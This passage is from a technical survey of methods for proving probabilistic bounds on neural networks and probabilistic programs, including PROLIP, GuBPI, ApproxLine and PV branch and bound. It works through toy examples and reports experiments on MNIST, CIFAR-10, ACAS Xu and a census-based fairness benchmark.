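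A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it has one Jacobian per piece, but the number of pieces can be exponential in the number of layers. PROLIP therefore bounds each entry of the Jacobian with an interval, a technique that Mangal and colleagues adapted from an earlier algorithm, Fast-Lip. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews the alternatives. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices takes little computation and gives a bound that holds for all inputs but is usually loose. Integer programming finds the exact Lipschitz constant for a region, but only for small networks.

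For the program above and the box in which both latent numbers lie between 0 and 1, PROLIP proceeds as follows:

1. It passes interval bounds through g, which gives x[1] in [0, 2] and x[2] in [0, 1].
2. It continues through the first layer of f, which gives u[1] in [−1, 2] and u[2] in [0, 3]. The Jacobian at this point is the weight matrix, [1 −1; 1 1].
3. It evaluates the tests. Since u[2] is never negative, the second row of the Jacobian stays (1, 1). But u[1] may have either sign, so PROLIP follows both branches. The first row is (1, −1) in one branch and (0, 0) in the other, and the intervals that cover both are [0, 1] and [−1, 0].
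4. It multiplies by the last weight matrix using interval arithmetic. The derivatives of y[1] now lie in [−1, 0] and [−2, −1], and those of y[2] in [1, 2] and [0, 1].
5. It takes the largest absolute value in each interval, which gives the matrix [1 2; 2 1], and computes its operator norm, 3.
6. It computes the diagonal of the box for x, √5 ≈ 2.24, which is the greatest possible distance between two inputs to f.
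7. It computes the probability that two independent latent vectors both fall in the latent box. Each latent number lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.341, so one vector does so with probability 0.117, and two vectors with probability 0.0136.

The result is the triple (3, 2.24, 0.0136). The true Lipschitz constant in this region is 2. PROLIP's bound is higher because the intervals in step 3 allow combinations of derivatives that neither branch produces. If the first latent number ranges only from 0.5 to 1, u[1] can't be negative either, and PROLIP finds the exact value of 2. The probability then falls to 0.0026.

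Mangal and colleagues prove PROLIP sound. For any box, if the program runs twice independently, then with at least the stated probability both latent vectors lie in the box and the outputs are at most k times as far apart as the inputs to f, where k is the first number in the triple. The theorem does not cover pairs with a latent vector outside the box.

### Three image classifiers

Mangal and colleagues ran PROLIP on three programs. One combines a generator of handwritten digits with an MNIST classifier that has three fully connected layers. The other two share a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. One of these has a small classifier with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the other has a large classifier with seven convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The generators end in a tanh layer, which pcat cannot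 express, but PROLIP can still analyse them because it needs only interval bounds from g, which the rule for non-decreasing functions provides.

For each program, they drew five random latent vectors and built three boxes around each by adding and subtracting 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 in all 100 dimensions. The last row below gives the largest probability that a latent box of each size can have, which occurs when the box is centred at zero. That row is not from their paper.

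| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Half-width 0.00001 | Half-width 0.001 | Half-width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.7 to 17.5 | 115.4 | 115.4 |
| Small CIFAR-10 | 181,000 to 325,000 | 421,800 | 421,800 |
| Large CIFAR-10 | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ to 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Largest possible box probability | 10⁻⁵¹⁰ | 10⁻³¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹⁰ |

The MNIST bounds are somewhat useful. If the top score leads by 10, a constant of 115.4 guarantees that the label stays the same for any change of Euclidean length up to 0.06, and a constant of 10.7 guarantees it up to 0.66. For the large CIFAR-10 classifier, the same lead guarantees the label only for changes below 10⁻¹⁴, which are too small for single-precision pixel values to represent for most colours.

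For half-widths of 0.001 and above, the bound is the same for every centre. Mangal and colleagues explain that the interval bounds on the generator's output then cover every possible image, so PROLIP is bounding the classifier's Lipschitz constant over its whole input space. The wrapping effect makes these intervals wider than the range of images the generator actually produces from such a tiny latent region.

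The experiment was mainly meant to measure running time. On the MNIST and small CIFAR-10 programs, larger boxes took longer because they left more tests undecided. The large classifier was much slower at every box size because PROLIP writes each convolution as a full matrix. The largest matrix has 131,072 rows and columns, or about 17 billion entries, nearly all zero. Mangal and colleagues expect that sparse matrices and a graphics processor, neither of which they used, would reduce the time considerably.

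Better Lipschitz bounds are also available now. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified local bounds that are substantially tighter than global ones, in time linear in the network's depth, but does not yet cover convolutional networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* reviews a more radical remedy, designing the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known before training. If that constant is small enough, the network satisfies probabilistic Lipschitzness with ε = 0 for every input distribution, so proving the property requires neither a generator nor boxes.

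### Why the boxes don't add up to a proof

PROLIP analyses one box at a time, but the specification concerns the whole distribution, so Mangal and colleagues sketch a search over many boxes. A component called the agent picks a latent box, and PROLIP analyses it. If the diagonal is at most r, the search adds the box's pair probability to a counter for close pairs. If the Lipschitz bound is also at most k, it adds the same probability to a second counter, for close pairs that satisfy the property. The search stops with a proof when the second counter reaches 1 − ε, or without one when it runs out of attempts. Mangal and colleagues did not implement the search or specify how the agent should choose boxes.

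The table suggests that no choice of boxes of these sizes would work. A standard normal number lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.0797, so a box of half-width 0.1 in 100 dimensions has a probability of at most 0.0797¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹⁰. A box around a randomly drawn centre, as in the experiment, more typically has a probability of about 10⁻¹³². No computer could analyse enough such boxes to cover a noticeable part of the distribution.

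Even unlimited computing time wouldn't help. A pair counts only if both latent vectors lie in the same box, so a box with probability p contributes p². The probabilities of non-overlapping boxes add up to at most 1, so their squares add up to at most the largest p. Boxes of half-width 0.1 therefore contribute at most 10⁻¹¹⁰ in total, even if they fill the latent space and PROLIP succeeds on every one.

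Larger boxes avoid this problem. A centred box of half-width 2.7 contains about half the distribution, but its Lipschitz bound is the same as the global one. The global bound makes the probabilities unnecessary, because one box covering the whole latent space shows that the MNIST classifier is 115.4-Lipschitz on everything the generator can produce. Probabilities would matter only for a smaller k, and only the smallest of the three sizes tested gave a smaller bound. Larger boxes can also fail the requirement that the diagonal be at most r. Once the bounds on the generator's output cover every image, with 784 pixels between −1 and 1, the diagonal is 56, which is the greatest distance between any two images. The search would therefore reject the box for any r that singles out close pairs.

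Another difficulty with the sketch concerns the condition in the specification. Mangal and colleagues point out that their stopping test is too strict. If only 20% of pairs are close, for example, the counter for close pairs that satisfy the property can never exceed 0.2, so it won't reach 0.9 even for a perfect network. An obvious correction is to divide this counter by the one for close pairs, which gives the conditional probability. The sketch computes this ratio but doesn't use it to decide when to stop.

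Using the ratio of the two counters would be unsound because it can exceed the true conditional probability. The counter for close pairs omits those the search hasn't reached, so it may be too small, and dividing by it can give too large a result. Suppose that 20% of pairs are close and that half of these satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so the true conditional probability is 0.5. If the search has examined only boxes whose close pairs all satisfy the condition, and these pairs have a total probability of 0.05, both counters are 0.05 and their ratio is 1.

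A sound lower bound on the ratio requires an upper bound on the probability that a pair is close. FairSquare obtains upper bounds for its own ratio by also collecting boxes outside the region of interest. Doing the same here would mean proving that some pairs are more than r apart, which requires a lower bound on the distance between images from two different boxes. PROLIP computes only the greatest distance within one box, so the only sound upper bound is 1, which makes the ratio no better than the original stopping test.

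### Line segments and restricted sampling

Other researchers have obtained useful guarantees by covering only part of a generator's latent distribution. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, consider only a line segment between two latent vectors. In one example, the ends of the segment represent a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and the points between them produce pictures of the head turning. Their tool, ApproxLine, computes sound bounds on the fraction of the segment for which a second network still recognises an attribute such as baldness.

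A ReLU layer bends a segment wherever a neuron's input crosses zero, so the segment becomes a chain of straight pieces. ApproxLine gives each piece a weight equal to its share of the original length. The number of pieces can grow quickly, so ApproxLine replaces groups of short pieces with boxes, each with the combined weight of its group. At the output, a box entirely inside the desired region adds its weight to both the lower and upper limits, and a box partly inside adds its weight only to the upper limit. ApproxLine divides the remaining pieces exactly.

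The networks had nearly 100,000 neurons in total. On 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was below 0.002, and the analysis took under 30 seconds. Sampling to the same precision with 99.99% confidence often exceeded the 60-second time limit, and a zonotope method proved nothing. In one test that gradually added a moustache to a face, ApproxLine showed that the "no beard" attribute kept its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. But a segment has zero probability under the normal distribution of the full latent space, so such a result applies to one chosen transformation, not to a randomly generated face.

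Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, keep full-dimensional boxes but change the distribution instead of trying to cover it. Their generators produce paths for a vehicle or drone, and the specification might require a path to stay clear of walls. The researchers search for latent vectors that give good paths and grow a box around each for as long as auto_LiRPA can prove that every path from the box meets the specification. They then sample only from the proved boxes, leaving the relative probabilities of latent vectors within them unchanged. The boxes may contain very little of the original distribution, but this matters only because their probabilities are so small that the program calculates with logarithms.

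Across four planning tasks, 8% to 47% of the paths from the original GAN generators met the specification. After the restriction, all of them did, as the proof guarantees. Interval bounds were too loose to be useful on these generators, so Giacomarra and colleagues used CROWN's linear bounds. PROLIP could also use linear bounds for its generator, because only the latent region has to be a box for its probability to be easy to compute. Running time depends heavily on the type of generator. One check took about two minutes for a GAN and two hours for a diffusion model, which produces its output by removing noise in several steps. The diffusion version could not handle the three-dimensional drone task.

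## GuBPI: interval bounds for general probabilistic programs

The restricted sampling of Giacomarra and colleagues is a form of conditioning, which pcat cannot express. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) introduced GuBPI, a tool that computes sound bounds for programs with both conditioning and loops. The *posterior* is the distribution a program defines after conditioning on its observations.

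### Two samplers that disagree

The main example is a pedestrian lost on a long road, between 0 and 3 km from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1 km, then shows a total distance of 1.1 km. The problem is to infer how far from home the pedestrian started.

```
start := sample Uniform(0, 3)
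x := start
distance := 0
while x > 0:
    step := sample Uniform(0, 1)
    distance := distance + step
    with probability 1/2: x := x + step
    otherwise:            x := x - step
observe distance from Normal(1.1, 0.1)
return start
```

Beutner and colleagues tried two standard sampling methods on this problem. They used the language Anglican for importance sampling, which weights independent runs, and Pyro for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to move from one run to the next. The two histograms of the starting point clearly disagreed, and nothing in the output showed which was wrong. Exact solvers such as SPPL could not resolve the disagreement because they don't accept unbounded loops or recursion.

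### Traces, weights and intervals

A *trace* is the list of random draws in one run. GuBPI's core language draws only uniform numbers between 0 and 1 and converts them to other distributions. In the trace (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8), the first number sets the pedestrian's starting point at 0.3 km from home. The pedestrian then walks 0.2 km away from home, because 0.4 is below 0.5, and 0.7 km towards it, because 0.8 is above 0.5. The walk ends after 0.9 km in total.

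The *weight* of a trace measures how well the run fits the observations. Here the weight is 0.54, the density of Normal(1.1, 0.1) at 0.9. A run with a distance of exactly 1.1 km would have a weight of 3.99. The posterior probability that the start lies in some range is the total weight of the traces that return a value in that range, divided by the total weight of all traces. Both totals are integrals, since there are infinitely many traces.

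GuBPI replaces each draw by an interval and runs the program with interval arithmetic. Each *interval trace* yields an interval for the returned value and another for the weight. Its volume, the product of the interval widths, is the probability that the draws fall inside it. The total weight of the runs that return a value in a set U then has two bounds:

- lower bound: add up volume × smallest weight for the interval traces whose value certainly lies in U
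- upper bound: add up volume × largest weight for the interval traces whose value may lie in U

For example, a program might make a single draw, p, for the unknown probability that a coin lands heads. If the coin has landed heads once, the statement `score(p)` multiplies the weight by p, the probability of that observation.

```
p := sample Uniform(0, 1)
score(p)
return p
```

| Interval for p | Volume | Weight | Contribution |
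|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | 0.25 | [0, 0.25] | 0 to 0.0625 |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.5] | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.25 | [0.5, 0.75] | 0.125 to 0.1875 |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.25 | [0.75, 1] | 0.1875 to 0.25 |

The total weight of the runs with p above 0.5 is between 0.3125 and 0.4375, and that of the other runs is between 0.0625 and 0.1875. The posterior probability that the coin favours heads is therefore at least 0.3125/(0.3125 + 0.1875) = 0.625 and at most 0.4375/(0.4375 + 0.0625) = 0.875. The true value is 0.75, and 100 equal intervals would narrow the bounds to 0.745 and 0.755.

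### Soundness and completeness

Beutner and colleagues prove that the lower bound holds for any collection of interval traces that don't overlap, since overlaps could count some runs twice. The upper bound holds for any collection that covers all runs except possibly a set of probability zero.

Their completeness theorem states that some collection brings both bounds as close to the true value as desired, under three conditions:

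- The program terminates with probability 1.
- It uses each random draw at most once in each test, at most once in each score and at most once in the returned value.
- Its basic functions are continuous on each of a countable number of boxes, and boxes can fill the set of inputs that a function sends to a given interval, up to a set with probability zero.

The restriction on reusing draws is needed because, as in the toy network, intervals don't record that two numbers depend on the same draw. If a program tests the sign of s − s for a draw s, the analysis can't decide the result, however narrow the interval for s, even though s − s is always zero.

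The theorem also allows an infinite collection of interval traces. A finite collection is always enough for a lower bound of any desired accuracy, but may not be enough for an upper bound. If the weight can grow without limit, every finite collection contains an interval trace whose largest weight is infinite, so the upper bound is infinite too.

### Bounding recursion with types

The pedestrian can take any number of steps, so no finite set of complete runs covers every possibility. GuBPI follows the program to a chosen depth and bounds the rest with an *interval type system*, which labels each expression with two intervals, one for its value and one for the factor by which evaluating it multiplies the weight. For a sum, GuBPI adds the operands' value intervals and multiplies their weight intervals.

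A recursive function's type is consistent if the whole function satisfies it whenever every call inside the function does. GuBPI starts with empty intervals and enlarges them until this holds. A function that adds 1 at every call would produce [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, so GuBPI replaces a growing upper end with infinity. This technique, called widening, ensures that the search ends.

For the rest of the walk, GuBPI infers a distance in [0, ∞] and a weight factor of exactly 1. Combined with the observation, even this wide interval can give a tight bound. If the steps so far add up to 2 km, the final distance lies in [2, ∞], where the density of Normal(1.1, 0.1) is at most about 10⁻¹⁷, so the unexplored runs add almost nothing to the upper bound. If the steps add up to only 0.5 km, the weight could be anything from 0 to 3.99, and GuBPI has to follow the program further.

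When every test on a path is linear, the draws that follow that path form a polytope, a region with flat sides. GuBPI then computes the volume of the polytope instead of filling it with boxes, which usually takes far fewer pieces.

### What the evaluation found

Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with a 2013 tool by Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani on 18 questions about programs without observations. GuBPI was slower on 14 of them, taking up to 124 seconds, but its bounds were narrower on all 18. On one question, the older tool bounded a probability between 0.43 and 2.02, and GuBPI bounded it between 0.744 and 0.767. On four questions the two ranges don't overlap, so at least one tool must be wrong. Beutner and colleagues flag three of these conflicts, and a simulation with a million samples supported GuBPI's bounds in all three.

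GuBPI took between 21 and 192 seconds on each of six recursive programs. The exact solver PSI can handle some of them only if the programmer stops the loop at a fixed depth, which changes the answer. In one case, stopping the loop after ten iterations produced a spike at 10 that the original program does not produce.

GuBPI took 84 minutes on the pedestrian program. Its bounds were tight enough to prove that Pyro's histogram was wrong, while the importance samples lay within them. In *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) trace the error to what seems to be an undocumented assumption in Pyro's implementation that every run makes the same number of draws.

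Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also failed on a mixture of two normal distributions, finding only one of the peaks. The usual way to detect such failures is simulation-based calibration, which repeatedly draws parameters at random, simulates data from them and runs the sampler on the data. After hundreds of repetitions, it checks whether the true parameters' ranks among the samples are evenly distributed.

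| Program | GuBPI | Simulation-based calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, one dimension | 39 seconds | 1 hour |
| Mixture, two dimensions | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Pedestrian | 1.5 hours | over 300 hours (estimate) |

Adding one dimension made GuBPI several hundred times slower. Beutner and colleagues acknowledge that its running time grows exponentially with the number of draws, and that programs with many conditionals can have too many paths even without loops. They recommend it mainly for testing inference software on small models.

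### Later methods for posterior bounds

In *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) avoid following paths one by one. For the pedestrian, they look for a polynomial h(x, distance) that is at least as large as the expected final weight from any point in the walk. It is enough to check that the average of h after one step does not exceed h before it. They apply this condition only while the position and the distance are at most 5 km, because any longer walk has a weight below 2.1 × 10⁻³³⁰.

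The polynomial method took two-thirds as long as GuBPI on this program and was up to 15 times faster on others, with comparable or tighter bounds. It also handles some loops that repeatedly multiply the weight by a number above 1. Such loops may have no posterior. For example, if a loop stops with probability 1/2 at each iteration and otherwise triples the weight, the total weight is infinite. Wang and colleagues warn that rounding errors in the numerical solvers they use can make the bounds unsound.

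Zaiser and colleagues restrict programs to whole numbers and discrete draws, which rules out most neural networks. One of their examples is the average number of throws it takes for a die to show a six, given that every throw was even. This average is 1.5, though most people expect 3. GuBPI cannot bound it because the number of throws has no upper limit.

The tool Diabolo follows the loop for a fixed number of iterations and bounds how much the remaining runs can contribute. A run continues past each throw only if the die shows 2 or 4, so after ten throws the remaining runs have a total probability of (1/3)¹⁰, about 0.00002. That is enough to bound probabilities, but to bound averages, Diabolo also searches for a geometric sequence that the remaining probabilities never exceed. Some programs have no such sequence.

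Later work on proving statements about probabilistic programs includes *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) and *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025). The second paper concerns properties of a program's behaviour over time.

### A trained network inside the program

Beutner and colleagues did not test GuBPI on any program containing a trained network, although their language can express one. The consequences of including one depend on how the programmer writes ReLU.

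If ReLU is written as a conditional, each neuron splits the run in two, so n neurons give up to 2ⁿ paths. The toy network from the first section has four paths. All the tests are linear, so GuBPI can use polytopes to compute the exact probability that y2 ≥ 2, which is 1/4. But a hidden layer of 50 neurons gives up to 2⁵⁰ paths, about 10¹⁵. With two inputs, at most 1,276 of them are possible, because 50 straight lines divide a plane into at most that many pieces. The published algorithm follows both branches of every conditional and has no step for discarding impossible paths early.

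Boxes make branching worse because GuBPI follows both branches when a box leaves the sign of a neuron's input undecided. It counts the box in each branch, so with ten undecided neurons, the upper bound can include the same box 1,024 times.

The alternative is to treat max(0, x) as a basic operation with its own interval rule, which the paper provides. The network then has a single path, and the difficulty shifts to the number of boxes. For the toy network, equal square boxes give these bounds on the probability that y2 ≥ 2:

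| Side of each box | Number of boxes | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 0.225 to 0.275 |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | 0.2475 to 0.2525 |

Shortening the boxes' sides to a tenth of their length makes the bounds ten times tighter, but it multiplies the number of boxes by 10ⁿ for n inputs. For an MNIST image, even halving the range of each of the 784 pixels produces about 10²³⁶ boxes.

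The completeness theorem does not cover this program, because y2 = max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b) uses both draws twice. Neural networks almost always break the theorem's condition against such reuse, since each neuron in a fully connected first layer takes every input. The bounds still converge here because the interval for y2 shrinks to a point as the box does, and y2 equals 2 with probability zero.

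A programmer could also declare the whole network a single basic operation and take its bounds from a tool such as auto_LiRPA. This would be sound because GuBPI requires only that the interval for each operation contain every possible result. Linear bounds would give conclusive bounds on larger boxes than intervals can, but splitting every input would still make the number of boxes grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

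### Conditioning as a way to exclude inputs

Suppose that y2 ≥ 2 is a violation and that the designer decides to reject every input with a above 1.5. One observe statement expresses this rule:

```
a := sample Uniform(-2, 2)
b := sample Uniform(-1, 1)
observe(a <= 1.5)
h1 := max(0, a - b)
h2 := max(0, a + b)
return (h1 + h2 >= 2)
```

The probability that this program returns true is the violation probability among accepted inputs:

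P(violation | allowed) = P(violation and allowed) / P(allowed)

The observation gives every run a weight of 1 or 0, so both totals are ordinary probabilities, here 1/8 and 7/8. The exclusion reduces the violation probability from 1/4 to 1/7. GuBPI's method with boxes of side 0.1 would bound this probability between 0.114 and 0.171.

Rejecting every a above 1 removes all violations except on a set with probability zero, but the same boxes prove only that the violation probability is at most 0.033, because the boxes just below a = 1 remain inconclusive. Rejecting every a above 0.9 lowers the upper bound to zero, but the system then rejects 27.5% of inputs instead of 25%. A coarse verifier can therefore still prove a strong statement if the system also rejects some harmless inputs.

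The conditional probability is misleading without the probability of acceptance, since a rule that rejects nearly every input can make the conditional probability very small. It also ignores any harm from rejecting an input. The observe statement changes only the calculation, so a deployed system needs a separate check to enforce the rule.

Exclusions of this kind avoid a problem with observing exact values of continuous quantities, such as the pedestrian's distance. Any exact value has probability zero, and dividing by zero is meaningless, so GuBPI uses densities as weights instead. Its bounds are sound for the program as interpreted with these weights. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* criticises this use of weights and constructs an alternative rule that also covers programs with loops and branches. The choice between the weights and this rule makes no difference when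 the allowed set has positive probability.

### World models in the Safeguarded AI programme

The toy program describes its environment in two lines. A similar guarantee for a self-driving car would need a model of roads, vehicles and people. The *Safeguarded AI* page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describes the agency's £59 million programme, which has funded research on languages for such models. The programme's approach combines a world model, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier that computes a quantitative guarantee.

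Staton calls probabilistic programming languages "one good candidate" for the world model. He thinks the model should be interpretable and cover subjects as different as physics and psychology. His example, written in the driving language Scenic, is a car that brakes with a random strength when a pedestrian comes closer than a randomly chosen threshold. He leaves open who would write a full model. According to HKUST's *Guest Details*, one of his ARIA grants concerns synthesising world models using machine learning.

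ARIA asked its theory teams to define languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. A University of Oxford project in the programme studies the mathematical theory of probabilistic programming. One of its aims is to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour when the model's probabilities are themselves uncertain. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) discusses how to combine such imprecise probabilities with posterior inference, but leaves open whether doing so would help in practice.

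ARIA revised the programme's original thesis to include AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities with only asymptotic guarantees rather than sound bounds. Guarantees of this kind did not prevent users from getting the wrong answer in the pedestrian example.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann aims beyond a single probabilistic language and wants the theory teams to find a common foundation on which people can build and combine many modelling languages. A specification might set an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Ammann considers neural networks more of a practical challenge than a semantic one, because a network is a continuous function. But the language needs to preserve the layout of the network's weights so that algorithms can exploit it.

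The programme's applications have changed more than its theory. Because AI capabilities advanced faster than expected, ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's initial focus. Eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Ammann intends to extend the work to control systems in areas such as energy and transport as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

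## Branch and bound: narrowing the probability of an unsafe output

With interval bounds, GuBPI's method needs 80,000 equal boxes to bound one probability on the toy network to an interval half a percentage point wide. Most of those boxes lie far from the line between the two outcomes, where a few large boxes would work just as well. Branch and bound avoids this waste by starting with a single box and splitting a box only when its bounds allow both outcomes. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use it to prove statements about every input in a region. PV (Probabilistic Verification), an algorithm that Boetius and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025, adapts it to bound probabilities.

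### The algorithm

PV bounds a probability of the form p = P(g(x) ≥ 0), where x is a random input and g(x) is a number computed from x and the network's output. The user chooses g to describe the event of interest. For example, if g(x) = y2 − 3, then p is the probability that the toy network's second output is at least 3.

PV keeps a list of undecided boxes, which at first contains only the whole input space. The lower bound ℓ on p starts at 0 and the upper bound u at 1. Each round has five steps:

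1. Take the N most probable boxes from the list.
2. Compute a lower and an upper limit on g over each of them, for example with CROWN.
3. If the lower limit is at least 0, the event occurs everywhere in the box. Add the box's probability to ℓ and discard the box.
4. If the upper limit is below 0, the event occurs nowhere in the box. Subtract the box's probability from u and discard the box.
5. Split each remaining box in two and put the halves back on the list.

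In symbols, for round t:

- ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + P(boxes proved to lie inside the event in round t)
- uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − P(boxes proved to lie outside the event in round t)

The gap between u and ℓ always equals the total probability of the undecided boxes. Deciding the most probable box therefore narrows the gap most, which is why the first step selects it. FairSquare's search also favours probable boxes, but looks for them with an SMT solver. PV replaces the solver with bound propagation, which needs far less computation and can process many boxes in parallel.

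How PV splits a box depends on the type of input. It cuts a bounded range in half, and it cuts at zero if the range is unbounded on both sides. If a range has a lower end l > 0 but no upper end, PV cuts at 2l or at 1, whichever is larger, so repeated cuts move outward exponentially until the remaining tail is too improbable to matter. For a categorical input such as occupation, PV separates one category from the rest. The rule that worked best in practice for choosing which input to cut was to try every possible cut with interval arithmetic and pick the one that gave the best bounds on g.

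The input distribution must have a formula for the probability of a box. Independent variables usually have one, as do mixtures and Bayesian networks built from them. Correlated normal variables don't, but they are a linear function of independent ones, so the user can add that function to the network as an extra first layer.

A specification may combine several probabilities. Demographic parity with threshold γ, for example, becomes

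p₁p₄ / (p₂p₃) − γ ≥ 0

where p₁ is the probability that a person is disadvantaged and gets the favourable decision, p₂ the probability that a person is disadvantaged, and p₃ and p₄ the same two probabilities for the advantaged group. PV runs one copy of the loop for each probability and combines the four intervals with interval arithmetic. It stops when the result lies entirely on one side of zero. The same method bounds the violation probability among accepted inputs, provided that linear inequalities define the allowed set.

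### The toy network in seven boxes

Suppose again that a is uniform on [−2, 2] and b on [−1, 1], and that an output y2 above 3 is unsafe. Since y2 equals 2a wherever it is at least 2, the output is unsafe only where a > 1.5. The exact probability of an unsafe output is 0.5/4 = 1/8.

Interval bounds approach this value slowly. Near a = 1.5, in a box whose width in b is w, the interval for y2 extends from 2a − w at the smallest a to 2a + w at the largest. It can decide the box only if a stays at least w/2 away from 1.5. A band of width w therefore remains undecided, however finely a verifier cuts a:

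| Strips in b | Width w | Undecided range of a | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 to 1.75 | 1/16 to 3/16 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.375 to 1.625 | 3/32 to 5/32 |

The table counts a box as decided if it reaches y2 = 3 only at its edge, since an edge has probability zero. Halving the gap takes twice as many strips, even though b does not affect whether y2 exceeds 3.

CROWN's linear bounds cancel b, so PV doesn't need to cut it at all. If PV halves the range of a each time, it proceeds as follows:

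| Range of a (all b) | Probability | Bounds on y2 | Result | Bounds on p so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 0 to 5 | split | 0 to 1 |
| −2 to 0 | 1/2 | 0 to 1.5 | safe | 0 to 1/2 |
| 0 to 2 | 1/2 | 0 to 4.5 | split | 0 to 1/2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 0 to 2.67 | safe | 0 to 1/4 |
| 1 to 2 | 1/4 | 2 to 4 | split | 0 to 1/4 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1/8 | 2 to 3 | safe | 0 to 1/8 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1/8 | 3 to 4 | unsafe | 1/8 to 1/8 |

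Seven boxes give the exact answer. PV would keep splitting the box from 1 to 1.5, because its test is slightly stricter about boundary values and the upper limit there is exactly 3. Each further split would halve the remaining excess in the upper bound.

### When the bounds are valid and when they meet

PV's bounds are sound if the limits on g are valid. The boxes never overlap, and every box that PV adds to ℓ lies entirely inside the event, so their total probability cannot exceed p. Likewise, the boxes that PV subtracts from u lie entirely outside the event, so their total probability cannot exceed 1 − p. This holds after every round, so a user can stop PV at any time and keep valid bounds.

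According to the plain-language summary of the conference version, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, PV always gives the correct answer. This is true in exact arithmetic, but PV, unlike FairSquare, does not protect its sums against rounding errors. Boetius and colleagues note that it could.

They prove that PV also reaches a verdict in finite time under four conditions:

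- The combined quantity, such as the fairness ratio minus its threshold, is not exactly zero, and g equals zero with probability zero.
- The limits on g converge as a box shrinks to a point. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both meet this condition.
- Repeated splitting eventually shortens every side of a box.
- Every undecided box with positive probability eventually gets its turn.

A user can usually satisfy the first condition by tightening the specification slightly. The third is harder to satisfy, because the splitting rule that performed best can go on indefinitely without splitting a particular input. Cutting the longest side at every k-th split fixes this with little slowdown. The main experiments used the rule without this fix, so their bounds are sound but PV was not guaranteed to finish.

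### What PV solved

Boetius and colleagues ran everything on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. PV took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. The gap was even larger on the slowest problems. On problems that both tools could solve, PV took at most 17 seconds, while FairSquare took up to 657.

A harder test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between uncrewed aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and outputs a score for each of five manoeuvres. SpaceScanner, a 2020 tool by Converse and colleagues, had already computed probabilities for one of these networks. It runs the network on a concrete input, records which ReLUs are active, and derives the polytope of all inputs that activate the same ones. Then it moves on to another polytope.

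The problems were to determine how likely each manoeuvre is when an input varies randomly around a reference point. PV took 21 seconds on average over 125 problems, compared with the 33 minutes that Converse and colleagues reported on faster hardware. The two sets of problems are similar but not identical, because the networks' training data is not public, so Boetius and colleagues had to draw their own reference points. Only two of the five inputs varied, which makes these problems much easier than the size of the network suggests.

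MiniACSIncome, a benchmark based on US census data, was created to find PV's limits. A network with ten neurons predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and PV checks demographic parity between the sexes. The benchmark's eight versions use between one and eight inputs, and a Bayesian network models the population. PV solved the first seven versions in under 30 minutes each but did not finish the eighth within an hour.

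All the inputs in this benchmark are discrete, so a program can also solve it by running the network on every possible person. This was faster than branch and bound with up to three inputs. The number of combinations grows from 38,000 with four inputs to 2.4 billion with eight.

The number of neurons affected PV's running time much less. With four inputs, PV took almost as long on a layer of ten neurons as on a layer of 10,000. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no more accurate on this task, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple.

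### Why the number of inputs is the main limit

Undecided boxes gather along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With d inputs, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so covering it with boxes of side s takes a number of boxes proportional to 1/sᵈ⁻¹. Their combined volume is proportional to s. Halving the gap between the bounds therefore means halving s, which multiplies the number of boxes by 2ᵈ⁻¹. That factor is 2 for the toy network with interval bounds, 16 for five inputs and 128 for eight. The estimate is too high when some inputs hardly affect the outcome, because PV can leave those inputs uncut.

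No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth on every network, because Marzari and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete even with uniform inputs. PV's more general problem is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula.

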